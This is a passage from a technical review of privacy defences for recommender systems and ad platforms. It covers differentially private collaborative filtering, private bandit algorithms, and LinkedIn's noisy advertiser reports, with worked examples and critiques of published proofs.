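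Ads can also match what a person is doing at that moment. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) turned off personalised ads and recommendations, then searched for subjects connected with health, sexuality and religion. The first result was still an ad on the same subject. Somebody looking at the screen learns little more from such an ad than from the search itself, whereas an ad based on last week's searches could reveal something new.

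Opting out of personalisation can lead to more ads and worse ones. In *More and Scammier Ads* (Mai, Coelho and colleagues, 2025), simulated YouTube users in five countries watched the same videos with different privacy settings. Turning off personalisation led to up to 30% more ads before videos, and the share of ads that were scams or otherwise predatory rose from 2.5% to 8.7%. With personalisation off, YouTube could still use the current video, search terms, time of day and general location to choose ads. Mai and colleagues suggest that advertisers bid less for people they know little about, which leaves more room for low-quality ads.

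A browser can limit tracking across sites without the companies' cooperation. *PriveShield* (2025) tested an extension that keeps a person's activity on different sites in isolated profiles, so that an advertising network cannot easily connect a visit to a shop with a later visit to a news site. The researchers first found 54 situations that produced retargeted ads in an ordinary browser. With the extension, the ads appeared in only five, and some of those may have been coincidences. The extension cannot stop a shop from using Ruth's account history to choose what it shows her on its own pages.

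## Defences that add noise to collaborative filtering

Unlike shorter lists or slower updates, adding noise to the statistics behind the lists can limit what an observer learns by any method.

### A private recommender for Netflix ratings

In 2009, two years before the Amazon experiment appeared, Mironov and McSherry, in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*, adapted several leading methods from the Netflix contest to satisfy differential privacy, the guarantee that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Their design has two parts. The first learns from everyone's ratings which films appeal to the same people, and this part needs noise. The second recommends films to one person. In outline, it works like this:

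1. The system adds up all the ratings, counts them, adds noise to both totals and divides one by the other to get an overall average. It then does the same for each film, but includes some imaginary ratings equal to the overall average. Suppose four people gave a film five stars and noise raises their total from 20 to 30. The film's average would be 7.5 stars, which is impossible. With 25 imaginary ratings of 3.6 stars, it is (30 + 90) / 29, or about 4.1.
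2. The system subtracts the film's average from each rating, then adjusts for users who rate everything high or low. What remains shows whether someone liked a film more than expected. The system limits these numbers to a fixed range so that no single rating has a large effect.
3. For each pair of films, the system multiplies each user's two numbers together and adds up the products. A high total means that the same people tend to like both films. Someone with a long history contributes to many pairs, so the system gives her less weight. It then adds noise to every total. The result is a noisy covariance matrix.
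4. The system smooths the matrix to reduce the damage from the noise. This costs no privacy, because it uses only numbers that are already noisy.
5. To make recommendations for Ruth, it combines the matrix with her own exact ratings.

Other customers can learn about Ruth only through the noisy matrix. Someone who can see her screen is better placed to learn about her, because the suggestions shown there still depend on her exact ratings.

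Several of the private versions predicted ratings better than Cinematch, the system Netflix was using at the time. Cinematch's typical error in the contest was about 0.95 stars, and the winning entry, which had no privacy protection, had a typical error of about 0.86. The typical error of those private versions was therefore less than a tenth of a star above the winner's. But the Netflix data suited this approach, since the average film had thousands of ratings. Mironov and McSherry proved their privacy guarantee and measured accuracy, but did not test an attack.

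### Why noise works better with more buyers

Two hypothetical shops sell the moss guide and the fern guide. In each shop, 20% of customers own each book and 12% own both. The covariance, calculated as on Hunch, is 0.12 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.08.

Each shop adds random noise, with an average size of 10, to the number of people who own both books. Ruth's purchase of the fern guide can change that number by only one, so the noise hides it. In differential privacy, noise of this size gives that number an ε of 0.1. The totals for each book would also need noise, which the table leaves out.

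| | Small shop | Large shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100,000 |
| Customers who own both books | 12 | 12,000 |
| True covariance | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Covariance if the noise is +10 | 0.18 | 0.0801 |
| Covariance if the noise is −10 | −0.02 | 0.0799 |

Ruth gets the same protection in both shops. The large shop loses almost no accuracy, but the small shop can no longer tell whether owners of one book are more or less likely than other customers to own the second.

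A huge shop has the same difficulty with its rare items. In the earlier example, 15 owners of the moss guide also had the fern guide, and three had the bankruptcy guide. With separate noise of this size on each number, the bankruptcy guide would appear to have more shared buyers than the fern guide about one time in four. The noise therefore does the most damage to the recommendation lists of the items that reveal most about individuals.

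### Daily updates and a list for every item

Calandrino and colleagues called private covariance matrices promising but objected that Mironov and McSherry had not considered updates. A live recommender keeps publishing new results, and each can reveal a little more about the same purchase.

If the shop publishes a new matrix every day with an ε of 0.1, simply adding the daily values gives a total ε of 36.5 after a year, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at 1, the shop would need to raise the average noise in the example from 10 to 365. More careful accounting can reduce the total, but it still grows with every release.

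Reusing the same noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the noise for the moss and bankruptcy guides is always +7. When Ruth's purchase raises the true number of shared buyers from three to four, the published number goes from 10 to 11, and an observer who compares the two days sees the change. If the shop draws fresh noise each day, the observer can average the published numbers. Over 100 days with no purchases, averaging reduces the noise to about a tenth.

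Other researchers had developed methods for publishing running totals privately, such as arranging partial sums in a tree. Calandrino and colleagues argued that these methods fail when a site publishes a list for every item. If Ruth owns 200 books and buys another, she changes the number of shared buyers for 200 pairs of books. To hide all 200 changes with a combined ε of 0.1, the shop would need to add noise with an average size of 2,000 to each number. Giving heavy buyers less weight, as Mironov and McSherry did, avoids this problem but makes less use of the customers who provide the most data. In 2011, Calandrino and colleagues considered it an open problem to build a private recommender that updates continuously.

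### A limit on private recommendations over time

In *On Differentially Private Online Collaborative Recommendation Systems*, Gilbert, Liu and Yu (2015) proved how much such a system must reveal in the worst case. In their model, a fixed number of new articles arrives in each round. Every "voter" votes for one of them, and the system recommends one to a "client", who reports whether he liked it. The votes are secret, but the client may try to infer them from his recommendations. The privacy guarantee covers everything a voter does over all the rounds, so it is much stronger than a guarantee for a single click.

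A voter is the client's peer if the client dislikes no more than R of the articles she votes for. Let P be the minimum number of peers, T the number of rounds, and D the maximum number of rounds in which the client likes more than one article. Gilbert and colleagues prove that any useful system must have an ε of at least about

(D + R + log T) / P,

multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. "Useful" here means only that the share of bad recommendations shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

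More peers give more privacy because each peer has less influence. For example, if T is 1,000, D is 50 and R is 20, the formula gives about 0.77 for 100 peers and 0.077 for 1,000. D matters because a client who likes only one article should get that article regardless of how a particular peer voted. If the client likes several, the system's choice among them can reveal more about the votes.

A system that ignores the votes and recommends articles at random has an ε of zero. Gilbert and colleagues found that ε jumps as soon as recommendations become useful and then hardly needs to rise as they improve further. They also designed a system that comes close to the best possible ε while making nearly as few bad recommendations as a system with no privacy protection.

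The result assumes that an adversary chooses both the votes and the client's tastes to make the task as hard as possible. Real readers' votes and tastes are unlikely to make it that hard, so a news site might do better than the formula suggests. Gilbert and colleagues did not measure an attack or test their system on real readers.

### The cost of not trusting the company

Under local differential privacy, each user's device randomises her data before the company receives it. In *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines*, Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié (2012) calculated how many users a recommender needs under this constraint. Their system tries to sort N films into groups so that the films in each group appeal to the same people. It publishes the groups, and each user's device chooses recommendations from them.

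If every user has rated a sizeable fraction of the N films, about N log N / ε users are enough. But most people have seen only a tiny fraction of a large catalogue. When each user has rated only w films, where w is small, the system needs at least about N²/w users. With 10,000 films and an ε of 1, the first formula gives about 92,000 users, while the second gives ten million if each user has rated ten films. Both formulas ignore constant factors, so they show how fast the required number of users grows but not how many a real service would need.

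The system needs so many users because it has no information about which films each of them has seen. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which each user knows the group of only one randomly chosen film. If users can say which film they know and what group it belongs to, the system needs about N log N of them. If each user can be asked only one yes-or-no question, most of the questions will concern films the user knows nothing about, and the number of users needed grows in proportion to N².

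The proof assumes that people watch films at random and that their ratings depend only on the groups that they and the film belong to. The N²/w limit also assumes that the system cannot adapt its questions to earlier answers. For systems that can, Banerjee and colleagues proved only a much lower minimum of about N log N, so such systems might need fewer people. They did not test an attack, but their guarantee would limit attacks by the company itself as well as by somebody who sees the published groups.

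Later researchers tried to keep more accuracy without trusting the company with everybody's data. Matrix factorization describes each user and item by a short list of numbers, and Hua, Xia and Zhong, in *Differentially Private Matrix Factorization*, developed a version in which the company never sees users' ratings. Xin and Jaakkola, in *Controlling privacy in recommender systems*, found that a moderate number of volunteers who share their preferences openly can be enough for reasonable accuracy, even if the system has no access to anyone else's data. A model built only from volunteers' data can't reveal Ruth's purchases to strangers if she isn't one of them, but the volunteers give up their own privacy.

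### Adding noise only for the busiest neighbours

User-based filtering predicts Ruth's rating of a film from the ratings of similar users, called her neighbours. *ReuseKNN* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2022) reduces the need for noise by relying on the same few neighbours as often as possible. One version, Gain, prefers neighbours who are similar to Ruth and have rated many of the films she has rated.

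The system uses a person's true ratings until it has used her as a neighbour about 93 times (the threshold varies slightly between datasets). After that, it uses her true rating 75% of the time and a random one otherwise.

The next table shows how many people pass the threshold and the average error of the predictions. The ratings run from 1 to 5, except on Last.fm, where they run from 1 to 1,000.

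| Dataset | People over the threshold: ordinary filtering | People over the threshold: Gain | Error without noise | Error with noise for everyone | Error with Gain and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 80% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Douban (films) | 97% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Goodreads (books) | 65% | 41% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ciao (films) | 8% | 8% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
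| Last.fm | Almost 100% | 80% | 47 | 128 | 115 |

Gain kept most of the accuracy on the four film and book datasets. But adding noise for everyone increased the error on them by only 0.03 to 0.09 stars, which seems worth accepting to avoid leaving anyone's true ratings exposed. On Last.fm, both approaches more than doubled the error.

Müllner and colleagues give the ε of this step as ln 3, or about 1.1, because the system is three times as likely to use the true rating as a random one. This understates ε, since the definition compares the probabilities of a particular output. Suppose the system uses a rating of five for Ruth. If she gave the film five stars, the probability was 0.75 + 0.25/5, or 0.80. If she gave it one star, the probability was 0.25/5, or 0.05. The ratio is 16, so ε is about 2.8. Suppose an observer thought Ruth had given either one or five stars, with equal probability.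 If he then worked out that the system had used a five, he could be 94% sure that she gave five. With an ε of ln 3, he could be at most 75% sure.

The first 93 or so uses have no such limit. An attacker who creates fake accounts similar to Ruth's could ask for predictions about dozens of films before the system added any noise to her ratings. She would be especially exposed if her tastes were unusual, because the system would seldom have used her as a neighbour before.

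Müllner and colleagues measured privacy risk by counting how often the system used a person's true ratings, rather than by running an attack. They point out that testing one attack shows only how well a system resists that attack. Their count avoids this problem, but it does not measure how much an attacker would learn from each use.

### Choosing ads at random

Advertisers pay according to how often an ad appears, so an advertising company can't add noise to its bills. In Laro, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations*, researchers at Apple proposed randomising the choice of ad instead. The company's server sends the user's device a set of candidate ads, and the device scores them using personal details that never leave it. It then chooses the ad with the highest score with probability

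e^ε / (a − 1 + e^ε),

where a is the number of candidates. The other ads share the remaining probability equally. The server can then count every ad exactly.

With ten candidates, the best ad appears 23% of the time when ε is 1 and 94% of the time when ε is 5. With 100 candidates and an ε of 5, it appears 60% of the time. If the server sends fewer candidates, the best ad is more likely to appear when it is among them, but it is also more likely to have been left out. The best results came from dropping ads that scored less than about a fifth of the top ad's score before personal details were considered.

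Laro and colleagues simulated the method with data from Alibaba and from Apple's search ads. When ε was 1, the method did worse than no personalisation, but when ε was 5, it came close to full personalisation in clicks, revenue and value to advertisers. A second method, which adds noise to each ad's score before choosing the highest, also failed to beat unpersonalised ads at low values of ε.

Unlike the noisy covariance matrix, this method also limits what an onlooker can infer from an ad on Ruth's screen. But an ε of 5 is a weak limit even for one ad, and ten ads could bring the total to 50. Laro and colleagues suggest mixing many users' reports together before they reach the server. This would make it harder for the server to connect an ad with Ruth, but it wouldn't hinder the onlooker, who already knows whose screen he is looking at. The method also doesn't protect her clicks, which is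 a problem when advertisers pay by the click. The researchers proved the guarantee and measured the commercial cost, but did not test what an observer could infer.

Antonova, Laro and colleagues (2025), in *Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities*, tried to reduce that drawback by taking into account that one person's data can affect some scores more than others. The simplest way of adding less noise to the more stable scores isn't private. In one of their examples, the first option always scores 0, and one person's data determines whether the second scores 0.5 or −0.5. Only the second score gets noise, which is always positive. If the system picks the first option, the second must have started at −0.5, so the choice reveals that person's data.

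They compared several private methods, including a new one. In every setting they studied, at least one method did better than adding the same amount of noise to each score. But none was always better, and each could do worse than choosing at random. The new method did best on all three real problems they tried. It works well when the highest-scoring options are also those whose scores one person's data can change most, as may happen with popular items that people disagree about. These tests again measured the quality of the choices, not the success of attacks.

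### LinkedIn's noisy reports

LinkedIn adds noise to the statistics it gives advertisers. *PriPeARL* (Kenthapadi and Tran, 2018) describes the system, which had by then been running for more than a year, and explains why a minimum audience size was not enough. An advertiser could target senior directors in the United States who had studied at Cornell. Thousands of people would match, but perhaps only one at a particular company, so a breakdown of clicks by company could reveal whether that person had clicked. Hiding small numbers would not prevent this, because some of the accounts may be the advertiser's own, as Korolova had pointed out about Facebook.

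LinkedIn's system adds noise to breakdowns by company, job title and other details. It calculates the noise from a secret key and the exact question, so an advertiser who repeats a question gets the same answer and cannot average the noise away. With an ε of 1 for each count, about 95% of the noisy counts were within two of the true count. That is accurate enough for a large audience but not for a very small one. More than half of the non-zero counts in the test data were no higher than about two. LinkedIn leaves out many of these small counts by showing only the ten largest groups in each breakdown.

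One click can affect many numbers, so Kenthapadi and Tran multiply six kinds of breakdown, three lengths of time and two levels of campaign to get a worst-case total ε of 36. That limit would let the odds change by a factor of about four quadrillion, and it covers only one of a member's actions. They acknowledge that such a figure may not be meaningful in practice. The fixed noise blocks some obvious attacks, but the proven limit is far too weak to show that others would fail. They measured how much the noise distorted the reports but not how often an attacker could still identify a click.

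LinkedIn also left the overall totals exact, because advertisers can count clicks on their own websites. Noise in the breakdowns therefore does not stop an advertiser who reaches only one person, as Merino and colleagues later did on LinkedIn.

A later LinkedIn system gives a stronger kind of guarantee, which covers all of a member's data. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that tells marketers which articles a chosen audience reads. A marketer could ask for the top articles among chief executives in India, then among chief executives either in India or at LinkedIn. Without noise, the difference between the answers could reveal what LinkedIn's chief executive had been reading, even if both groups were large.

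The service adds noise to the rankings and the counts, and can cut off a list before it reaches articles with too few readers. It also gives each marketer a privacy budget. A list of ten articles with counts typically uses about 20 units, and the service stops answering queries once the budget runs out. A budget is a practical way to handle repeated releases, but it would be hard to apply to a shop's related-items lists, which anyone can read without an account.

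The budget protects less if either of two assumptions fails. Rogers and colleagues assume that marketers don't share their results, since two who did would have twice the budget. The service also renews the budget regularly, for example every month, assuming the data will have changed. If Ruth reads articles about debt every month, the old and new results could together reveal more about that habit than a single budget allows. Rogers and colleagues prove a limit for each budget and test how useful the answers are, but don't test an attack.

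### Checking the guarantees against attacks

A valid proof of differential privacy covers every attack, so a test in which one attack fails adds little. But a test can reveal that a guarantee is wrong. For example, Chi and colleagues' attack on noisy histories succeeded more often than the stated ε seemed to allow. A test is also useful when the proven limit is very weak, as it is for LinkedIn's advertising reports. There, a test could show whether a realistic attacker learns much or almost nothing.

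In their 2025 survey of membership inference, He and colleagues call for studies that measure attack success, recommendation quality and the overhead of the defence together. They also call for studies to report how many members an attack identifies while rarely mistaking non-members for members. Average accuracy can hide the people at greatest risk. For example, if half the people tested are members, an attack that identifies 5% of members with near certainty and guesses about everyone else is right only about 51% of the time.

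The simulation on Netflix ratings would be a good way to test noisy related-items lists. Researchers could add noise to the similarity scores, rerun the 2011 attack at several values of ε, and compare how many ratings the attack still finds with how much worse the lists become.

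## Defences for recommenders that learn from each click

A shop can update its related-items lists once a day, but a bandit algorithm learns from every click. A private version has to make thousands of choices from noisy records without losing too many clicks. Researchers measure this loss as **regret**, the total reward an algorithm misses by not always choosing the best item. If the best headline would get eight clicks per 100 readers and the site gets seven, its regret grows by one click for every 100 readers.

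### The tree method

To choose between headlines, a site needs a running total of the clicks on each one. Suppose 1,024 readers see a headline, and the site calculates a noisy total after each reader, counting 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The first reader's click affects all 1,024 totals. If the site splits the privacy parameter ε evenly, each total gets ε/1,024. With Laplace noise, which is standard in differential privacy, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 1,448/ε. When ε is 1, that is more than the number of readers.

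The **tree method**, which Wang and colleagues trace to two papers from 2010 and 2011, adds noise to blocks of consecutive readers instead. There are blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to one block of all 1,024. The site adds up the clicks in each block, adds noise to the sum once, and combines blocks to get a running total. For example, it needs six blocks for the total after 700 readers:

| Readers | Size of block |
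|---|---|
| 1–512 | 512 |
| 513–640 | 128 |
| 641–672 | 32 |
| 673–688 | 16 |
| 689–696 | 8 |
| 697–700 | 4 |

Each reader belongs to 11 blocks, one of each size, so changing one click changes 11 sums by one each. The site can therefore use ε/11 for each block, which gives the noise in a block a standard deviation of √2 × 11/ε, or about 15.6/ε. A running total needs at most ten blocks, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most √10 × 15.6/ε, or about 49/ε.

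An observer cannot isolate the last reader's click by comparing totals, because the total after 701 readers includes a new block with its own noise. He cannot average the noise away either, because the site keeps each block's noise fixed.

Even so, 49 is a lot of noise for 1,024 readers, because if 8% of them click, the true total is only about 82. The method works much better for large audiences, because the noise grows far more slowly than the number of clicks. With about a million readers, the same click rate and an ε of 1, the true total is about 84,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 133.

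The site can keep a separate tree for each headline without using more of its privacy budget, because each click belongs to only one headline. It never has to publish the totals. If it chooses headlines using only the noisy totals, its choices have the same privacy guarantee as those totals.

### Learning in batches

A site can use even less noise if it learns less often. In a method by Azize and Basu, the site shows the same item to a run of readers, averages their clicks once, and adds noise to the average. Each time the item returns, its run is twice as long. The site uses only the item's latest run, so each click affects a single noisy average. For a run of 512 readers, the noise is equivalent to miscounting the clicks by about 1.4/ε.

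The disadvantage is that the site ignores about half of its data and cannot drop an unpopular item in the middle of a run. Even so, in a simulation with five items, 10 million rounds and an ε of 1, two versions of the method had about a tenth of the regret of two older private algorithms, one of which used the tree method.

Other researchers had conjectured that an algorithm must discard old clicks to achieve the lowest possible regret. *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy* disproved this in 2025 with two algorithms that also learn in batches but sum all the noisy batches so far. Each batch adds noise, but there are so few batches that the noise soon becomes small compared with the number of clicks.

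### The least that privacy can cost

Azize and Basu also calculated how much regret any private bandit algorithm must have. With K items and T rounds, the regret in the worst case is at least the larger of

√(T(K − 1)) / 27 and (K − 1) / (131ε).

The first limit applies even without privacy, and the second comes from differential privacy. Privacy therefore raises the minimum only when ε is small enough.

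With a million rounds and 100 items, the first limit is about 369 and the second is 0.76/ε, so the second is larger only if ε is below about 0.002. Azize and Basu put this threshold at 0.05, apparently because they inverted a fraction. These are lower limits, and they do not show that any algorithm can reach them. In the guarantee for Azize and Basu's own algorithm, privacy accounts for most of the regret when ε is below about 0.04, ignoring constant factors. For ε between 0.002 and 0.04, these results do not establish whether privacy has to add much regret.

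A second lower limit depends on how different the items are. Take two headlines that 8% and 3% of readers click on. In a long run, the regret must be at least about

ln T × 0.05 / min(0.022, 0.3ε),

where 0.05 is the gap between the headlines and 0.022 measures how hard it is to tell them apart from their clicks. Privacy matters here when ε is below about 0.07. With a million readers, the site must lose roughly 32 clicks without privacy and 230 if ε is 0.01. Both are small compared with the 80,000 clicks that the better headline would get.

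A simulation by Azize and Basu supports this formula. They used one item with an 80% chance of a reward and four with a 10% chance. For these values, the formula puts the change at an ε of about 0.27, and in the simulation their algorithm's regret stopped depending on ε at around 0.3.

The 2025 paper raised the proven lower limit for yes-or-no responses such as clicks, for every value of ε. Its algorithms come as close to this limit as the designer wants over a long enough run. Researchers have therefore largely settled how much protecting single clicks reduces a recommender's performance when the set of items is small and the recommender has no information about individual users.

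### How LinUCB chooses items

Most recommenders also use descriptions of their items, so that a click on one article about pensions affects the chances of another. **LinUCB** describes each item by a list of numbers, x, and assumes that the expected response is a weighted sum of them. It estimates the weights, θ, as follows:

1. It keeps a matrix A, which records how often it has shown items with each feature. A starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and the system adds xxᵀ for each item it shows.
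2. It keeps a list of reward totals, b, and adds x to it after a click.
3. It estimates θ as A⁻¹b.
4. It shows the item with the highest value of x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The second part is an allowance for uncertainty, and α controls its size.

Suppose each article is about either finance or gardening. If A starts as the identity matrix and α is 1, the calculation is simple:

| Subject | Times shown | Clicks | Estimated weight | Allowance | Score |
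|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 99 | 30 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gardening | 24 | 6 | 6/25 = 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

LinUCB shows a gardening article next. Finance has done better so far, but the system knows less about gardening.

### Two places to add noise

Wang and colleagues describe Neel and Roth's (2018) private version of LinUCB, which uses the tree method to add noise to the reward totals, b. One more click on a finance article always raises the finance total by one, so the noise needed does not fall as the system learns.

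Wang and colleagues instead add noise to the estimated weights. One more finance click raises the finance weight from 0.30 to 0.31. After 999 finance articles, one more click would raise it by only 0.001, so less noise is enough to hide the click. They call this idea **dynamic global sensitivity**.

They prove a limit on how far one changed response can move the weights. Responses range from −1 to 1, so one can change by at most 2. The weights then move by at most 2L divided by the smallest eigenvalue of A, where L is the greatest length of an item's list of numbers. The smallest eigenvalue shows how much the system has learned about the feature, or mixture of features, that it knows least about. If this is at least λ₀t/16 after t rounds, the weights move by at most

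32L / (λ₀t).

Here λ₀ measures how varied the available items are. The paper's summary of the result leaves out t, but the proof includes it. If L is 1 and there are ten features, λ₀ cannot exceed 0.1. When λ₀ is 0.1, the limit is 0.32 after 1,000 rounds and 0.032 after 10,000.

Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that earlier methods could not benefit from this effect. LinUCB divides the reward totals by the amount of evidence, so noise in the totals also matters less over time. An error of five clicks changes the finance weight by 0.05 after 99 articles but by 0.005 after 999. They also compare the noise in their weights with the noise in the older method's totals, although the two are on different scales.

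### Tests on simulated and Last.fm data

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 artificial items with ten features each. In each round, the system chose from ten of these items. They also used records of 1,892 Last.fm users and 17,632 artists. In each Last.fm round, the system chose from 25 artists, only one of whom the user had listened to.

Ordinary LinUCB did best on both datasets, followed by the new private method and then Neel and Roth's. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because Neel and Roth's satisfies the stricter definition in which δ is zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ.

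They also tested how many recommendations change after one altered reward. In the artificial data, they ran each algorithm for 500 rounds and raised one reward by 0.5 at the start or after 100 or 200 rounds. For Last.fm, they ran 5,000 rounds and changed a single response at the start or after 1,000 or 2,000 rounds. Clearly fewer recommendations changed with the new method than with ordinary LinUCB. With Neel and Roth's method, a similar number changed on average, but the number varied more. Later alterations had less effect with all three. The study gives the counts only in graphs.

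This test supports the idea that a click matters less as data accumulates. But it is not a good measure of privacy, because one changed recommendation can reveal a click, as in the example with three users.

The privacy settings were also weak. Most of the tests used an ε of 2 and a δ of 0.1. Even with δ at zero, an ε of 2 lets an observer go from 50% to 88% confidence about a click. A δ of 0.1 is far too large, since it would let a system publish every click one time in ten.

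### Doubts about the proof

The privacy guarantee depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the system can choose from a random and varied selection of items in every round. They say that this generally holds in practice, especially when the available items keep changing. But the smallest eigenvalue of A depends on the items the system shows, and a good recommender may end up showing similar ones. If it showed finance articles for months, one gardening click would still move the gardening weight by 0.04.

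Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, criticise a related assumption, that the items a system chooses will be varied enough for it to learn every weight. They point out that this assumption largely removes the difficulty of exploring and may fail badly if the system rarely sees a certain feature. Such a failure would only make recommendations worse in most private algorithms, but in Wang and colleagues' method it could also leave too little noise to hide a click. As a remedy, they suggest adding random noise to the items' descriptions, which increases regret.

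The limit of 32L/(λ₀t) also seems to apply much later than the paper states. With λ₀ and δ both at 0.1, the paper allows it after about 740 rounds. But the longer formula from which the paper takes it is

λ₀t/4 − 8 ln((t + 3)/δ) − 2√(t ln((t + 3)/δ)).

The formula's lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue is still negative after 10,000 rounds, so it gives no useful limit. The bound does not reach λ₀t/16 until about 176,000 rounds. The eigenvalue may grow faster than the formula guarantees, but the proof doesn't show this for tests of 500 or 5,000 rounds.

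A more basic problem is that the tree method relies on each click affecting only the blocks that contain it, which is true of reward totals but not of estimated weights. Suppose the first 100 finance articles get 30 clicks and the next 100 get another 30. The finance weight goes from 30/100 to 60/200, so it stays at 0.300. If one of the earlier readers had not clicked, it would have gone from 29/100 to 59/200, a rise of 0.005. A click in the first hundred therefore affects how much the weight changes during the second hundred.

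Wang and colleagues recognise that each change depends on earlier data. They rely on an analogy with online convex optimisation, a related learning problem in which each step depends on the system's earlier choices. But the analogy does not cover b, a term in their formula for the change that includes the earlier clicks themselves. The published algorithm also appears to draw new noise for a block each time it uses that block, which would let an observer average some of the noise away.

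No later paper appears to have disputed the proof. The method may still make clicks harder to infer, but these gaps are a good reason not to rely on its stated ε.

*Concentrated Differential Privacy for Bandits* offers an alternative for systems that need to protect only clicks. Its method adds noise in batches and keeps the data from earlier batches. For a fixed number of features, the paper proves that the extra regret grows only with the square of log T, compared with √T for Wang and colleagues' method. The newer method uses a different measure of privacy, so the two can't be compared directly at the same ε.

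### When a user's own recommendations must hide her tastes

The methods so far protect clicks but not context, such as a user's age or past purchases. Shariff and Sheffet (2018) tried to protect both in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*. They found that useful personalisation is impossible if the privacy guarantee covers the user's own recommendations.

Suppose a site has one article about gardening and one about finance. Gardeners click only on the first and investors only on the second, and Ruth's context tells the site which she is. To hide this in its recommendation, the site can be at most e^ε times as likely to show her the gardening article if she is a gardener as if she is an investor. A site that serves both groups equally well can then show the right article with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52% when ε is 0.1 and 73% when ε is 1.

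With an ε of 1, about 27 of every 100 readers get the wrong article, however much the site has learned. The regret is "linear", meaning it grows in proportion to the number of readers. An ordinary bandit algorithm makes fewer mistakes per reader as it learns.

Shariff and Sheffet therefore adopted joint differential privacy, which does not cover Ruth's own recommendation. They used the tree method to add noise to the statistics that determine everyone else's recommendations. According to Chen and colleagues, the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the context and response of every later user. But it does not protect Ruth from onlookers, advertisers who get reports on what she saw, or anyone who can read the company's records.

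Repeated visits are a further difficulty because one record in these papers usually means one visit. If Ruth clicks on an article about bankruptcy on Monday and the site uses this to personalise her page on Tuesday, the click becomes part of Tuesday's context. It is then in two records, so a guarantee for one record does not fully cover it.

### Newer results for personalised recommendations

The extra regret that privacy adds to Shariff and Sheffet's method grows with √T, so the system loses more clicks to privacy as it serves more people. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reduced this extra regret to an amount that depends on ε and the number of features but hardly at all on the number of users, and they describe joint privacy as almost "for free". However, they assume that users arrive at random, while Shariff and Sheffet allow an adversary to choose them. The part of Chen and colleagues' regret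 bound unrelated to privacy also grows quickly with the number of features, except in a version for systems with only a few items to choose from.

*Differential Privacy in Kernelized Contextual Bandits via Random Projections*, by Pavlovic, Salgia and Zhao, covers tastes that a weighted sum can't describe. Its algorithm's extra regret is again inversely proportional to ε, but also grows with the complexity of the tastes.

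A weighted sum does not fit clicks very well, because it can predict an impossible click rate such as 120%. Logistic regression, a generalised linear model, keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The main method of Chen and colleagues covers generalised linear models but assumes that users arrive at random. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) gives an algorithm with joint differential privacy that does not need this assumption. Because no simple formula gives the weights, the algorithm has to add noise while searching for them.

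The algorithm adds less noise by changing its policy only occasionally. The timing of these changes depends on users' data and so could reveal something about them, but Sarmasarkar proves a limit on this leak too. Privacy adds a term to the guarantee that, like the main part, grows with √T. When ε is 1 or less, this term is at least as large as the main part, though the paper describes it as only a correction.

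Attias, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private*, avoid adding noise to the same data repeatedly. Each batch of users is twice as large as the last. After each batch, the system fits a private model to it, discards the data and uses the model to choose items for the next. Each person's record enters only one model, so ε does not add up over time.

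The same approach works with many kinds of model. For a finite set of possible models, privacy multiplies the guaranteed regret by about 1 + 1/√ε, which is 2 when ε is 1 and about 4 when ε is 0.1. The privacy guarantee holds for any sequence of users, unlike that of Wang and colleagues' method, so it remains valid even if the assumptions about users are wrong, although the recommendations may then be worse.

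Attias and colleagues tested their algorithms on 100 datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 rounds each, with ε from 1 to 8 and δ of 0.00001. Losses rose gradually as privacy got stronger. With ε of 1, a version that deliberately explores neglected options did best on two of the three datasets they discuss in detail, and performed almost as well as a system told the right answer every time.

These results are encouraging, and the δ is much more sensible than the one Wang and colleagues used. But the datasets were classification problems, in which the system had to choose the right label, rather than records of how people responded to recommendations. The researchers also did not test an attack, and they chose the best settings separately for each dataset and privacy level, which a new service could not do in advance.

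### Adding noise before the company sees the data

*Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2021) explains that local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds the noise, increases regret much more than joint privacy does. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) has since almost settled how much regret is unavoidable, with an algorithm whose guaranteed regret is only about √d times the lower limit, where d is the number of features. But this algorithm may take far too long to run when there are many features, according to Chen and colleagues, who offer a faster one with a weaker guarantee.

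The **shuffle model** is a compromise in which devices add less noise and an intermediary mixes up the messages from many users before the company receives them. This makes it harder for the company to connect a message with Ruth, but she has to trust the intermediary.

The regret of early shuffle algorithms grew with T^(3/5), which is about 4,000 for a million users, ignoring other factors. Hanna, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Stochastic Linear Bandits*, reduced this to √T, or 1,000, plus a term proportional to 1/ε. Their result is for a system that does not adapt to each user's context, but the regret of Sarmasarkar's shuffle algorithm, which does, also grows with √T.

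The next table compares some of these guarantees for a million users and ten features. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so readers can use it to see how the guarantees change with ε, but not to estimate how many clicks a real service would lose.

| Type of privacy and source | Formula | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint: Shariff and Sheffet | d√T + d^(3/4)√(T/ε) | 15,600 | 27,800 |
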